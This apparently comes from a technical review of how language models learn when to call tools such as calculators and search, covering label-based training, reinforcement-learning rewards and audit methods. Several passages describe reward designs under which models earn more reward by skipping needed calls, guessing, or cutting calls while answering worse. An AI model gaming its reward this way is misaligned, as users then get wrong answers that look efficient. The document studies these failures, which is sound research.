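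Training reduced Llama's overuse rate on GSM8K from 66.2% to 37.8%, and its accuracy barely changed. On MATH, its tool calls per question fell from 1.93 to 0.88, but its overuse rate fell only from 35.6% to 35.2%. Llama seems to have learned to stop repeating calls rather than recognize problems it could solve alone.

One possible reason is that all the trained models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, learned from the same labels, although Cheng and colleagues found that models differ in when they need a tool.

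### Labels from the model's own answers

In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question repeatedly without a tool. They score the question by how often the answers are right or, where the right answer is unknown, by how often the answers agree with each other. In "implicit" training, questions that score below a chosen threshold become examples of calling the tool, and the rest become examples of answering directly. In "explicit" training, the model learns to state its confidence with each answer, and software calls the tool if that confidence is too low.

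The researchers judge the results by accuracy minus a charge for each call:

utility = accuracy − a × (share of questions with a call).

In the arithmetic results, a is 0.2 for a calculator, so the penalty for a call is a fifth of the value of a right answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy (calls) | Utility | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy (calls) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 63.0% (0%) | 63.0 | 67.0% (0%) | 67.0 |
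| Always call | 99.0% (100%) | 79.0 | 99.0% (100%) | 79.0 |
| Free choice, no training | 90.3% (75.0%) | 75.3 | 95.7% (83.4%) | 79.0 |
| Implicit, labels from agreement | 80.1% (30.9%) | 73.9 | 82.7% (17.2%) | 79.3 |
| Implicit, labels from right answers | 96.7% (45.2%) | 87.7 | 97.6% (37.9%) | 90.1 |
| Explicit, labels from right answers | 93.3% (33.8%) | 86.5 | 97.3% (28.8%) | 91.5 |

Both models became more accurate after training on examples labeled by correctness than they were when choosing freely, and they made far fewer tool calls. This is good evidence that examples can teach a model when to call a tool. Labels based on agreement among a model's answers worked less well, as one would expect if a model repeats some of its mistakes.

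Whether the trained models are better than a fixed policy depends on a, the charge for a call relative to the cost of an error. With implicit training on right answers, Llama loses 2.3 points of accuracy compared with always calling, but makes 54.8 fewer calls per 100 questions. Always calling is therefore better if a is below 2.3/54.8, or about 0.04. If a call costs $0.002, always calling is better when an error costs more than about 5 cents. The method is more useful for expensive tools, such as the stronger reasoning model that Xu and colleagues also tested as a tool.

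Implicit training also fixes the balance of cost and accuracy, so a developer who wants a different one has to train the model again. After explicit training, the developer only has to change a threshold, but the model must attempt an answer before every call, which wastes time on long calculations.

Labels from the model's own failures don't always teach the decision. Sun and colleagues used such labels, and their models gave better answers but didn't learn well when to call a tool. The preference training by Zeng and colleagues doesn't need these labels because it compares attempts at the same question.

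### Learning through cooperation

In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) replaced labels with a game for three copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B. One copy, the asker, receives a question but has no tools, and consults the other two, the helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other can search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper can search, answer, or give an answer marked as uncertain. The asker then gives the final answer, and the group's reward is the accuracy of that answer minus a small penalty δ for each search.

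In one example, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. The Wikipedia helper searches and correctly answers that it came from the Forges de Pompey. The PubMed helper guesses Australia but marks the guess as uncertain, so the asker ignores it. If the PubMed helper had sounded confident, the whole group could have lost its reward.

A simplified version of the game shows when this incentive works. Suppose the Wikipedia helper is right 80% of the time if it searches, the PubMed helper 30%, and either helper 20% if it guesses. Each search reduces the searcher's reward by 0.05, and the asker chooses at random between two equally confident answers. If only the Wikipedia helper searches, the PubMed helper's expected reward is 0.80. If the PubMed helper also searches and answers confidently, its expected reward falls to (0.80 + 0.30)/2 − 0.05 = 0.50. The Wikipedia helper should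 search because searching raises its accuracy by 0.60, which is more than the 0.05 penalty. The rule for a single tool call uses the same test. If the two search tools are almost equally good, the game no longer determines which helper should search.

The researchers ran the game 32 times for each question. They found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained the model on the best attempt that followed it. Averaging made lucky guesses less likely to become training examples. They repeated this for three rounds, then tested the model alone. The table compares the trained model with the original and with one trained directly on examples of when to answer and when to express doubt. All three could search Wikipedia. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

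| Questions | Original model: score (searches) | Direct examples | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.423 (97.2%) | 0.542 (13.6%) | 0.538 (18.2%) |
| PopQA (less popular subjects) | 0.338 (99.5%) | 0.293 (18.8%) | 0.321 (48.0%) |
| Natural Questions | 0.407 (97.8%) | 0.395 (9.2%) | 0.404 (20.5%) |
| EntityQuestions | 0.521 (99.4%) | 0.373 (13.1%) | 0.434 (36.2%) |

The cooperatively trained model searched most on PopQA, where Wikipedia was useful, and least on biomedical questions, where searching nearly every time lowered the score. The last two sets were new to both trained models. On EntityQuestions, both searched too little, and the model trained on direct examples had the larger loss.

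When Eisenstein and colleagues told the asker which helper had given each answer, the trained model became worse at marking its uncertain answers. The asker could judge an answer by its source, so the helpers had less incentive to mark uncertainty accurately. This supports the claim that the game's incentive teaches models to mark their uncertain answers. The researchers tested the method only with search, so it is unclear how well it would work with calculators.

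### When the labels no longer fit

Labels describe a model at the time they are collected, and training can make them wrong. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger model. The labels came from five attempts by the original model. After supervised training on the labels alone, Qwen3-4B kept only 13.3% of its original performance on mathematics. Most of the labels marking a question as solvable were therefore probably wrong for the trained model, which would have to send the stronger model far more questions than the labels indicated.

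Such a collapse is avoidable. Qwen3-4B kept 95.0% of its performance when the examples included explanations it had written itself, and about 100% when the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. But even when training does no harm, the labels become outdated if the model later improves, just as a fixed digit limit would. The model then makes needless calls, though with a calculator these add little overhead.

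Copying a stronger model's decisions is riskier, because the examples reflect the stronger model's limits. GPT-5.5 can usually multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, but tests by Baherwani and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.7 would get about two thirds of its answers wrong if it did the same.

In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure with images. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on tool calls by the stronger Qwen3.6-plus, and its accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details, fell from 77.5% to 59.7%. The stronger model could locate the area to crop and gave its coordinates directly. The smaller model learned to do the same but often cropped the wrong area, and it never used the detection tool that could have found the right one.

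Examples with correct answers can still teach a smaller model the wrong decision, because the stronger model that produced them can answer correctly without a tool that the smaller one needs. *MENTOR* (2025), which keeps only examples with correct answers, warns that a correct solution may also contain more tool calls than necessary.

Mao and colleagues instead built most of their examples from questions that the smaller model had failed. They kept a tool's result only if it helped a panel of eight models, including small ones, to answer. Supervised training on these examples avoided the damage but left accuracy on V\* unchanged at 77.0%.

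Testing the model again after training gives new labels to replace those that have gone out of date. At ten attempts per question, relabelling 10,000 questions takes 100,000 answers. The cooperative game includes this step, because the newly trained model plays it again in each round and produces the next set of examples.

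## Teaching the decision with reinforcement learning

Labels that show when to call a tool go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because each update is based on the results of the model's recent attempts. The developer no longer has to label which questions need a tool, but does have to choose a reward. A badly chosen reward can teach the model to call tools unnecessarily or to stop calling them.

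### How group-relative training works

Most recent work on this problem uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model produces a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16, and software gives each one a reward. Training then compares the rewards within the group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R),

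where R<sub>i</sub> is the reward for rollout i and A<sub>i</sub> is its advantage. If the advantage is positive, training makes the tokens that the model wrote in that rollout more probable. If it is negative, training makes them less probable.

Suppose a model attempts 4,817 × 6,392 four times. Three attempts give the right product, using zero, one and three tool calls, and the fourth gives a wrong product with no calls. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four attempts were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

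### What a reward for right answers does to tool calls

This outcome-only reward reinforces the attempt with three calls as strongly as the one with none. Because needless calls carry no penalty, the model can come to make more of them, as Qwen2.5-7B did when Zeng and colleagues trained it this way.

The same reward can also make calls disappear. It reinforces calls that make a right answer more likely and discourages calls that make a right answer less likely, so the result depends on how well the model uses the tool during training. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which used Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose too. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, and calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12.

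When Mao and colleagues trained their image model with a reward based only on the outcome, its tool calls fell to zero while its total reward kept rising. They point out that each call adds ways to fail, because the model's code may not run or the tool may misread the image. A model that starts out using a tool badly may therefore stop using it before learning to use it well.

GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Ma, Yang and colleagues note that training may therefore penalize a correct tool call when the final answer is wrong. For example, if a model sends the right expression to the calculator but miscopies the result, 30790264, training discourages the call as well as the copying mistake.

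### A flat charge for each call

The obvious remedy for needless calls is to charge for every call:

R = z − kn,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of calls and k is the charge. The table shows the advantages of the same four attempts.

| Attempt | No charge | k = 0.1 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | +0.58 | +0.90 | +1.36 |
| Right, one call | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.52 |
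| Right, three calls | +0.58 | +0.13 | −1.15 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | −1.66 | −0.73 |

With the higher charge, training discourages the right answer with three calls more than the wrong answer with none.

Subtracting a small fixed penalty k from the reward for each tool call seems like a reasonable starting point. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model is right with probability p alone and q with one call, then the call earns more reward on average when q − k > p. This is the expected-value rule with k = c/L, where c is the cost of a call and L is the cost of an error, so a $0.002 call and a $1 error would give a penalty of 0.002.

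GRPO changes this calculation because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a question is so hard that all four attempts fail, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whether k is 0.4 or 0.002, because their rewards differ only by the penalty for calls, and the division cancels k. Training then discourages calls on the questions where the model most needs help. Once the model stops making calls, it can't discover that a call would have worked.

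*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tried adding a reward for making few tool calls to the reward for a right answer. It found that the model could earn more reward by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong.

A different problem arises on questions that the model always gets right. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, show that attempts with more tool calls than average then get negative advantages. The penalty is meant to discourage extra calls mildly, but dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the effect strong. In their tests, training with the penalty inside the reward became unstable after about 1,100 steps and collapsed.

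### Comparing each attempt with the fewest calls

Wang and colleagues avoid rewarding wrong answers by multiplying the two parts of the reward instead of adding them. In their method, Optimal Tool Calls (OTC), an attempt with m calls earns z × r. Let n be the fewest calls with which the model has so far answered the question correctly, and c the most calls it may make. Their formula for r then simplifies to

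r = cos(πm/(2m + c)) if n = 0,

r = sin(πm/(m + n)) if n is at least 1.

With a limit of three tool calls, if the model has solved a question without any calls, a right answer earns a reward of 1 with no calls, 0.81 with one and 0.50 with three. If the model has always needed at least one call, a right answer earns 1 with one call and 0.71 with three. A wrong answer earns 0.

On the factual questions in Natural Questions, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with OTC averaged 0.99 searches per question and reached 44.4% accuracy. With ordinary GRPO, it averaged 1.70 searches and reached 39.9%. On the competition mathematics test AIME 2024, where the tool was Python, OTC reduced calls from 2.1 to 0.7 per question and accuracy stayed at 36.7%. On three other combinations of model and AIME test, accuracy fell by about 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

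A second version of OTC penalizes every call and doesn't keep track of n. It achieved the paper's largest reduction in tool calls, 68.3%, without hurting the larger model much. But the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. This model's "tool productivity", the number of right answers per call, still rose by 51.3%, so a model can score higher on that measure while answering fewer questions correctly.

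Tracking the minimum protects necessary calls only until the model answers the question correctly without one, which it may do by luck. After one lucky answer, n is 0 and a right answer with one call earns 0.81. *CARE-PO* (2026) likewise objects that OTC's standard drifts as the model changes, because it comes from the model's own attempts.

The formula's penalty for calling a tool may also not suit the task. A model that multiplies correctly 85% of the time alone and 99% of the time with one calculator call can expect a reward of 0.85 without the call and 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.80 with it, so it gets more reward by skipping the calculator. Skipping it is the right choice only if an error is less than about seven times as bad as a call.

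Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, use a similar baseline for searches. Half of the reward measures how closely the answer matches the correct one. The other half, for answers close enough to count as right, is

e<sup>−0.75 × max(0, m − n)</sup>.

One search more than the minimum lowers this term from 1 to 0.47. The formula does not limit the penalty to questions the model can answer from its own knowledge, although the researchers describe it that way. If the fewest searches that ever led to a correct answer was two, a correct answer that takes three still loses reward.

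LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than a comparable system with similar accuracy. On HotpotQA, the penalty alone reduced searches from 2.16 to 1.03 per question, but it also lowered the answer score from 51.3 to 49.3. The full system, which also adds written lessons from earlier attempts to the training prompts, made 1.62 searches per question and scored 54.1. According to the paper, the model trained without those lessons became too conservative and failed to look up information it needed.

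### Paying for calls that help

Mao and colleagues take the opposite approach and pay a bonus for successful calls on questions where tools help. They measure this before reinforcement learning begins. The model first answers each question 16 times without tools. If at most eight answers are right, it tries eight more times with tools it may use or ignore. A question gets a weight w of 0.5 if at least two of these attempts succeed with a tool and at most one succeeds without. It gets 0.2 if exactly one succeeds with a tool. Questions that the model answered correctly 9 to 15 times out of 16 get a weight of 0. The reward is

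R = z + 0.2f + wb − 0.05 × max(0, n − 6),

where f is a score for correct formatting and n is the number of calls. The term b is 1 if the answer is right, the model used a tool and no call caused an error.

On a question with a weight of 0.5, a right answer earns 1.5 with a tool and 1 without, before the formatting score. A lucky guess therefore earns less than a successful call, whereas under OTC it earns more. On easy questions the model gets no extra reward for calling a tool, but it also gets no penalty until the seventh call. The reward keeps the model from abandoning its tools but does little to discourage one or two needless calls.

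To test the weights, the researchers trained another model with a bonus of 0.2 on every question. It did worse on all nine tests, scoring 77.0% instead of 85.9% on V\*, for example, and it performed more useless operations, such as redisplaying an unchanged image. But like any labels collected before training, the weights can go out of date.

### Scoring accuracy and efficiency separately

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward will always mix up accuracy and efficiency, because a right answer with many tool calls can score the same as a wrong answer with none. Their method, hierarchical decoupled policy optimization (HDPO), computes a separate advantage for each goal and combines the two only when it updates the model. The accuracy advantage compares all attempts in the group. The efficiency advantage compares only the attempts with right answers, using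 a score of 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of tool calls.

The table applies HDPO to the four attempts at 4,817 × 6,392. The efficiency scores of the three right answers have a mean of 0.583 and a standard deviation of 0.312. The last column adds the accuracy advantage to the efficiency advantage multiplied by 0.15, the weight that worked best. This column leaves out the limits that the method places on each update.

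| Attempt | Efficiency score | Efficiency advantage | Accuracy advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | 1 | +1.34 | +0.58 | +0.78 |
| Right, one call | 0.5 | −0.27 | +0.58 | +0.54 |
| Right, three calls | 0.25 | −1.07 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

All three right answers keep a positive combined advantage. If fewer than two attempts are right, HDPO ignores efficiency, so unlike a flat penalty, it doesn't discourage tool calls when every attempt fails. The model therefore has to learn to answer a question before training rewards it for making fewer calls.

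Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code or search. They report tool use of 2%, compared with 98% after ordinary GRPO. They give these figures as an example and do not report call rates alongside their detailed accuracy results, so it is hard to tell on which tasks the calls disappeared. Metis was also more accurate than the model trained with GRPO on the same data, scoring 91.1% instead of 88.7% on V\* and 54.1% instead of 51.0% on difficult questions about charts. However, accuracy is still sensitive to the efficiency weight. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five tests in this comparison, to 87.4% on V\*.

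### Can a model learn to guess?

HDPO gives the top efficiency score to any correct answer produced without a tool call, including a lucky guess. A model is unlikely to guess an eight-digit product, but if it guesses on questions with four options, it will be right about a quarter of the time. On such questions, the accuracy term must outweigh the reward for guessing.

The model learns to call a tool when the tool clearly helps. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a hard question, eight without a tool and eight with one call each. One attempt without the tool is right by luck, and seven of the attempts with a call are right. The lucky guess has the highest combined advantage, +1.40, while each right answer with a call gets +0.94. But the seven failed guesses get −1 each. The average advantage is −0.70 for answering directly and +0.70 for calling, so the model learns to call.

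The accuracy term is too weak when the model is usually right without the tool. If all 16 attempts are right, the accuracy advantages are zero, so training favors direct answers. With the same even split and a tool that never fails, the two terms balance when the model is right about 92% of the time without the tool. A model that is right 95% of the time would learn to skip the calculator and get one answer in 20 wrong.

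Rewarding accuracy also can't correct the decision if a group of attempts contains no tool calls to compare with. If a model calls a tool in 2% of its attempts on a question, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no call. The model could then keep guessing on that question even though a call would nearly always give the right answer.

### Learning to react to irrelevant text

Rewarding a model based on how many tool calls it makes doesn't show why it makes them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with rewards for correct answers to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 mathematics questions, where Python is useful. During training, they added the same irrelevant text, such as a label resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. They then added that text to mathematics questions and counted the unnecessary searches.

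| Text added to the factual questions | School mathematics: search rate without → with the text | Harder mathematics: search rate without → with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 0.9% → 40.1% | 2.7% → 22.6% |
| `[REFERENCE]` | 1.2% → 21.3% | 1.8% → 9.5% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 0.0% → 9.5% | 1.7% → 23.4% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Accuracy was also lower with some of the added text. The model trained with the instruction about tags solved 93.4% of the school problems without that instruction and 81.6% with it.

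The opposite test showed little effect. The researchers added text associated with programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics questions during training. When the same text appeared with factual questions, needless use of Python rose by at most 5.2 points, hardly more than in a model trained without the text. The model had also learned little about mathematics during training, with its accuracy staying at 45% to 50% while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%.

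Yang and colleagues conclude that a model forms such associations only for a tool it has learned to use well. The text's meaning also matters, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when they paired programming text with factual questions. But the experiment covered only two tools and one small model, with one short training run per condition, so some other difference between search and Python could explain part of the result.

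The association also depended on how consistently the text appeared with factual questions. For the instruction about tags, the effect on harder mathematics was still 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the text were factual, but it disappeared at 70%. A developer could create a similar pattern by accident. If nearly all the calculator examples in a training set were invoices, the model might learn to call the calculator when the word "invoice" appears instead of when the multiplication is hard.

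### A judge that decides which calls are necessary

To remove the effect, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 nano judge every call during training and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the added text raised needless searches by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics stayed about as high. These results come from mathematics questions, which never require a search, so they don't show whether the model still searched when it needed to on factual questions.

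The judge's instructions define a call as necessary only if "a competent model" couldn't answer correctly without the tool. This definition works for a web search on a mathematics problem, because hardly any model needs the search. It works less well for a calculator call on 4,817 × 6,392. Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 can usually multiply such numbers without written steps, but GLM-4.7 usually can't. A judge that used GPT-5.5 as its standard of competence would label the calculator unnecessary for both models.

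The penalty could then teach a weaker model to skip calls it needs. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time alone and 99.9% of the time with a calculator. If the judge considers the call unnecessary, the model's expected reward is 0.60 without the call and 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 with it. The model would learn to answer directly and be wrong 40% of the time.

The problem gets worse with several calls. A right answer earns 0 if the judge rejects two of its calls, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. *CARE-PO* warns that an efficiency reward can equalize the scores in a group in this way, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. The judge is also told to count double-checking as unnecessary, although a second call can reveal that a tool has returned a wrong result.

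A judge would work better if it had the particular model's success rate without the tool. The developer can measure this rate directly, as Mao and colleagues did, and use the judge to identify obviously irrelevant calls.

### Reducing calls on easy questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, measure unaided ability during training instead of before it. In each group of 16 attempts, at least two must answer without tools. The instructions forbid calls in these attempts, and the software blocks any that the model tries to make. The method then multiplies the reward for each attempt by

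d + (1 − d)e<sup>−(m − n)</sup>,

where d is the share of wrong answers in the group, m is the number of calls and n is the fewest calls in any right answer in the group. If 12 of the 16 answers are right, including one without a tool, a right answer with one call keeps 53% of its reward. If only two are right, it keeps 92%. The penalty is therefore smaller on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

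But d combines attempts with and without tools, so a question can look easy because the tool works well. Suppose the model answers correctly in all 14 attempts that use one call each, and in one of two unaided attempts. Then d is 1/16, and each right answer with a call keeps 41% of its reward. The unaided attempts average a reward of 0.5, so training favors answering directly even though every attempt with a call was right. Counting only the unaided attempts would avoid this error, but two attempts are too few for a reliable estimate.

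Fang and Sun also use the group's success rate. They penalize tool calls only when the answer is right and the model gets that question right more than 20% of the time. To keep training stable, they compute the efficiency advantage separately and limit its size to roughly that of the accuracy advantage. In the running example, a right answer has an accuracy advantage of +0.58. The efficiency term can lower this to about +0.06 but, ignoring a small constant in the formula, not below zero.

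Both papers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on the school math problems in GSM8K and the much harder problems in AIME 2024. The table compares ordinary GRPO with each paper's method.

| Method | GSM8K: calls per question | GSM8K: accuracy | AIME 2024: calls per question | AIME 2024: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1.08 → 1.01 | 90.8% → 92.0% | 0.93 → 1.00 | 23.3% → 30.0% |
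| Fang and Sun | 0.83 → 0.02 | 91.0% → 92.8% | 2.02 → 1.45 | 33.8% → 37.1% |

The model trained by Chen and colleagues became more accurate, but it still called a tool about once per school problem. The 18.3% reduction in calls they report for it came from factual questions, where searches fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question and the average answer score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. Their method also weights some tokens more heavily based on the model's confidence, so the gains in accuracy don't come from the tool penalty alone.

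Fang and Sun provide better evidence that a model can learn to be selective about calling tools. Their model almost stopped calling Python on school problems but kept most of its calls on competition problems, and it became more accurate on both. With the tool blocked, it also scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the GRPO model. This supports the argument that training with fewer calls can improve a model's own reasoning.

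The limit on the efficiency term seems to matter. In a test with a smaller model that could make at most one call, putting the penalty directly into the reward reduced calls on AIME 2025 from 0.97 to 0.27 per question and accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0%. With the limit, the model made 0.70 calls per question and accuracy stayed at 26.7%. The drop in accuracy is only two problems out of 30, so the instability in training is stronger evidence for the limit.

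Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain mostly hard problems, and they call for a test set that ranges from easy to hard, like When2Tool.

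## Auditing a model's decisions to call tools

Training can change how often a model calls a calculator without making it better at choosing when to call one. To judge those choices, a developer or outside evaluator has to compare the model's calls with how well it performs without the tool and how much the tool improves its performance.

### Three conditions for every question

The comparison that Wu and colleagues made between models also works as an audit of a single model. The evaluator asks each question under three conditions:

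- **No tool.** The model answers alone, which gives p, its unaided accuracy.
- **Forced call.** The model must use the tool, which gives q, its accuracy with the tool.
- **Free choice.** The model decides, and the evaluator records both the answer and whether it made a call.

The wording of the question, the token limit and the temperature stay the same throughout. Wu and colleagues have published four of their question sets, so others can rerun parts of their comparison.

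In the no-tool condition, the evaluator should remove the tool's description from the prompt, not just block calls to it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, studied two models that can crop and enlarge part of an image. Showing them the tool but forbidding its use lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 42.6% for one model and from 53.0% to 40.0% for the other. An evaluator who only blocked calls would therefore underestimate what a model can do alone and label too many questions as needing the tool.

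When Gemma 3 didn't make a required search, Wu and colleagues' software made the call anyway, with the user's question as the input. This can work for a search engine, but a calculator can't evaluate a word problem. An evaluator should record forced calls that fail for this reason separately, because they fail when the model hasn't written a call, not because the tool is useless.

Each condition needs repeated runs. The no-tool condition needs two separate sets of runs, one for sorting the questions and one for the comparison, so that regression to the mean doesn't distort the results. With 1,000 questions and ten runs per question in each set, the audit requires 40,000 answers.

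### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

Suppose an evaluator audits two models on 1,000 multiplications. Without a calculator, each model always gets 700 of them right and gets the other 300 right half the time, so each needs the calculator for those 300. Model A writes every calculator call correctly, while Model B makes a mistake in one call out of 20. The table shows invented results for one run in which the models choose when to call the calculator.

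| | Model A: questions | Model A: right | Model B: questions | Model B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, called | 210 | 210 | 300 | 285 |
| Needed, not called | 90 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Not needed, called | 40 | 40 | 600 | 570 |
| Not needed, not called | 660 | 660 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **955** | **1,000** | **955** |

Both models score 85% without a calculator and 95.5% when they can choose whether to use one. But all of Model A's errors come from calls it failed to make, and all of Model B's come from calls it made. An instruction to use the calculator sparingly could raise Model B's accuracy to 98.5% if the model dropped only the 600 unneeded calls. The same instruction would probably lower Model A's accuracy. Forcing a call on every question would raise Model A's accuracy to 100% and lower Model B's to 95%.

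In the arithmetic tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar mismatch rates, but Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly underused it.

### How many runs a need label requires

The table assumes that the evaluator knows which questions each model can answer reliably. A few right answers don't establish that. If a model fails a question with probability f, it gets n independent attempts right with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that n straight successes leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

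f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>,

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Straight successes | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An evaluator needs 299 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To allow for one failure, the evaluator has to plan 473 runs. The runs should use the same temperature that people will use, because repeats at temperature 0 mostly reproduce the same answer.

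Ten straight successes, the standard Cheng and colleagues used, are therefore weak evidence that a call is "not needed". A model that fails a question 10% of the time has a 35% chance of meeting this standard, and one that fails it 5% of the time has a 60% chance. Some of the 1,526 calls that counted as unneeded for Qwen3-8B may therefore have guarded against a real risk of error. The standard also gives a call about a 10% chance of being labeled "needed" when the model fails the question only 1% of the time.

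The number of runs an audit needs depends on the decision it will inform. In the earlier example, where a $0.002 calculator call gives 99% accuracy, the model should answer directly only if its own accuracy is at least 79% when an error costs one cent, or 98.8% when an error costs a dollar. It takes 13 straight successes to establish the lower figure and 249 to establish the higher one.

Running 1,000 questions 299 times each requires 299,000 answers. An evaluator who only needs the average failure rate of a group of questions can use far fewer. After the ten-run test, the evaluator draws 299 questions at random from those labeled "not needed" and runs each once more. If all 299 answers are right, the group's average failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, although a few questions in it may still fail often. The original ten runs can't be used for this estimate, because the evaluator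 chose the questions for having no failures in those runs.

### Separating gains from harms

Ma and colleagues split the effect of offering a tool into four parts by comparing each question's result with and without it:

accuracy with the tool available − accuracy without it = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm.

Call gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong alone and right after a call, and call harm is the share that it gets right alone and wrong after a call. The other two terms, schema gain and schema harm, cover answers that change even though the model makes no call. They are named after the tool description, or schema, in the prompt.

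Suppose Models A and B each get 150 of 1,000 questions wrong without a calculator, and having one available changes the results only on questions where they call it. Model A calls it on 105 of the 150 and corrects them all, a call gain of 10.5 points, and spoils no right answers. Model B calls it on all 150 and corrects 142, but also turns 37 right answers wrong. Its net gain is 14.2 − 3.7 = 10.5 points, the same as Model A's.

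Each term is a product of three factors. For call gain, these are the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, the share of those on which it calls the tool, and the share of those calls that lead to a right answer. Model A's call gain is 0.15 × 0.70 × 1.00, and Model B's is 0.15 × 1.00 × 0.947. Model A loses call gain by not calling on 30% of the questions it gets wrong alone, while Model B always calls on such questions but makes errors in carrying out some of the calls.

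Ma and colleagues tracked their two image models during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. By their measure, more than 70% of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when the models had no tool. Harm from the tool fell steadily, but call gain levelled off in one model and declined in the other. A developer who looked only at scores with the tool could have credited all the improvement to better tool use.

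They also examined 370 questions that one model still got wrong after training, even with the tool available. The model made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82. On the other 99 of the 370 questions, the model did call the tool, but it cropped the wrong area in 52 cases and misread a good crop in 37, and in the remaining 10 the target was still hard to see. The two researchers thought enlarging the image would help on the 82 questions, but it might not have helped this model, which often cropped the wrong area when it did call the tool. Forcing the model to call the tool on the same questions would test whether it helps.

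Answers given without a tool call may also change by chance. If Model A answered the 90 questions for which it made no call independently in each condition, about 22 answers would go from right to wrong and about 22 from wrong to right, whatever the prompt contained. The evaluator can allow for this by using the second set of no-tool runs to see how many answers change by chance.

### Testing what the model responds to

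A model may call a calculator because a product is hard to compute, or because the prompt contains a word that often came before calls in training. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. The rule for a single call, (q − p)L > c, predicts how a model with good judgment should respond to each change.

| Change to the prompt | Response of a model with good judgment |
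|---|---|
| Higher price for a call | Fewer calls, starting where the tool adds least |
| Higher cost of an error | More calls, wherever the tool is more accurate than the model |
| Both amounts multiplied by ten | No change |
| Harder numbers | More calls, from the point where unaided accuracy drops |
| Irrelevant wording | No change |

If a model is right 85% of the time alone and 99% of the time with a calculator, and each error costs $1, the model should use the calculator if a call costs 10 cents but not if it costs 20 cents. If each error costs $2, the model should use the calculator at 20 cents too.

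Sun and colleagues tested an instruction to use tools sparingly, which is a vaguer version of the price change. They measured its effect by dividing the loss of accuracy by the reduction in calls per task. For Qwen3-4B, the loss per call saved was 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. A model with good judgment would have kept most of its calls on hard tasks and given up the others. But the instruction didn't include a price or the cost of an error, so it didn't imply any particular number of calls. An audit should state both in dollars. Wu and colleagues stated only the price.

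To vary how much an error matters, an evaluator could ask for 4,817 × 6,392 once as a rough figure for a conversation and once for an invoice on which a mistake costs $500. To vary difficulty, the evaluator can lengthen the numbers, but should also include products such as 4,000 × 6,000, which is easier than the running example but has the same number of digits. A model that judges difficulty only by the number of digits would treat the two alike.

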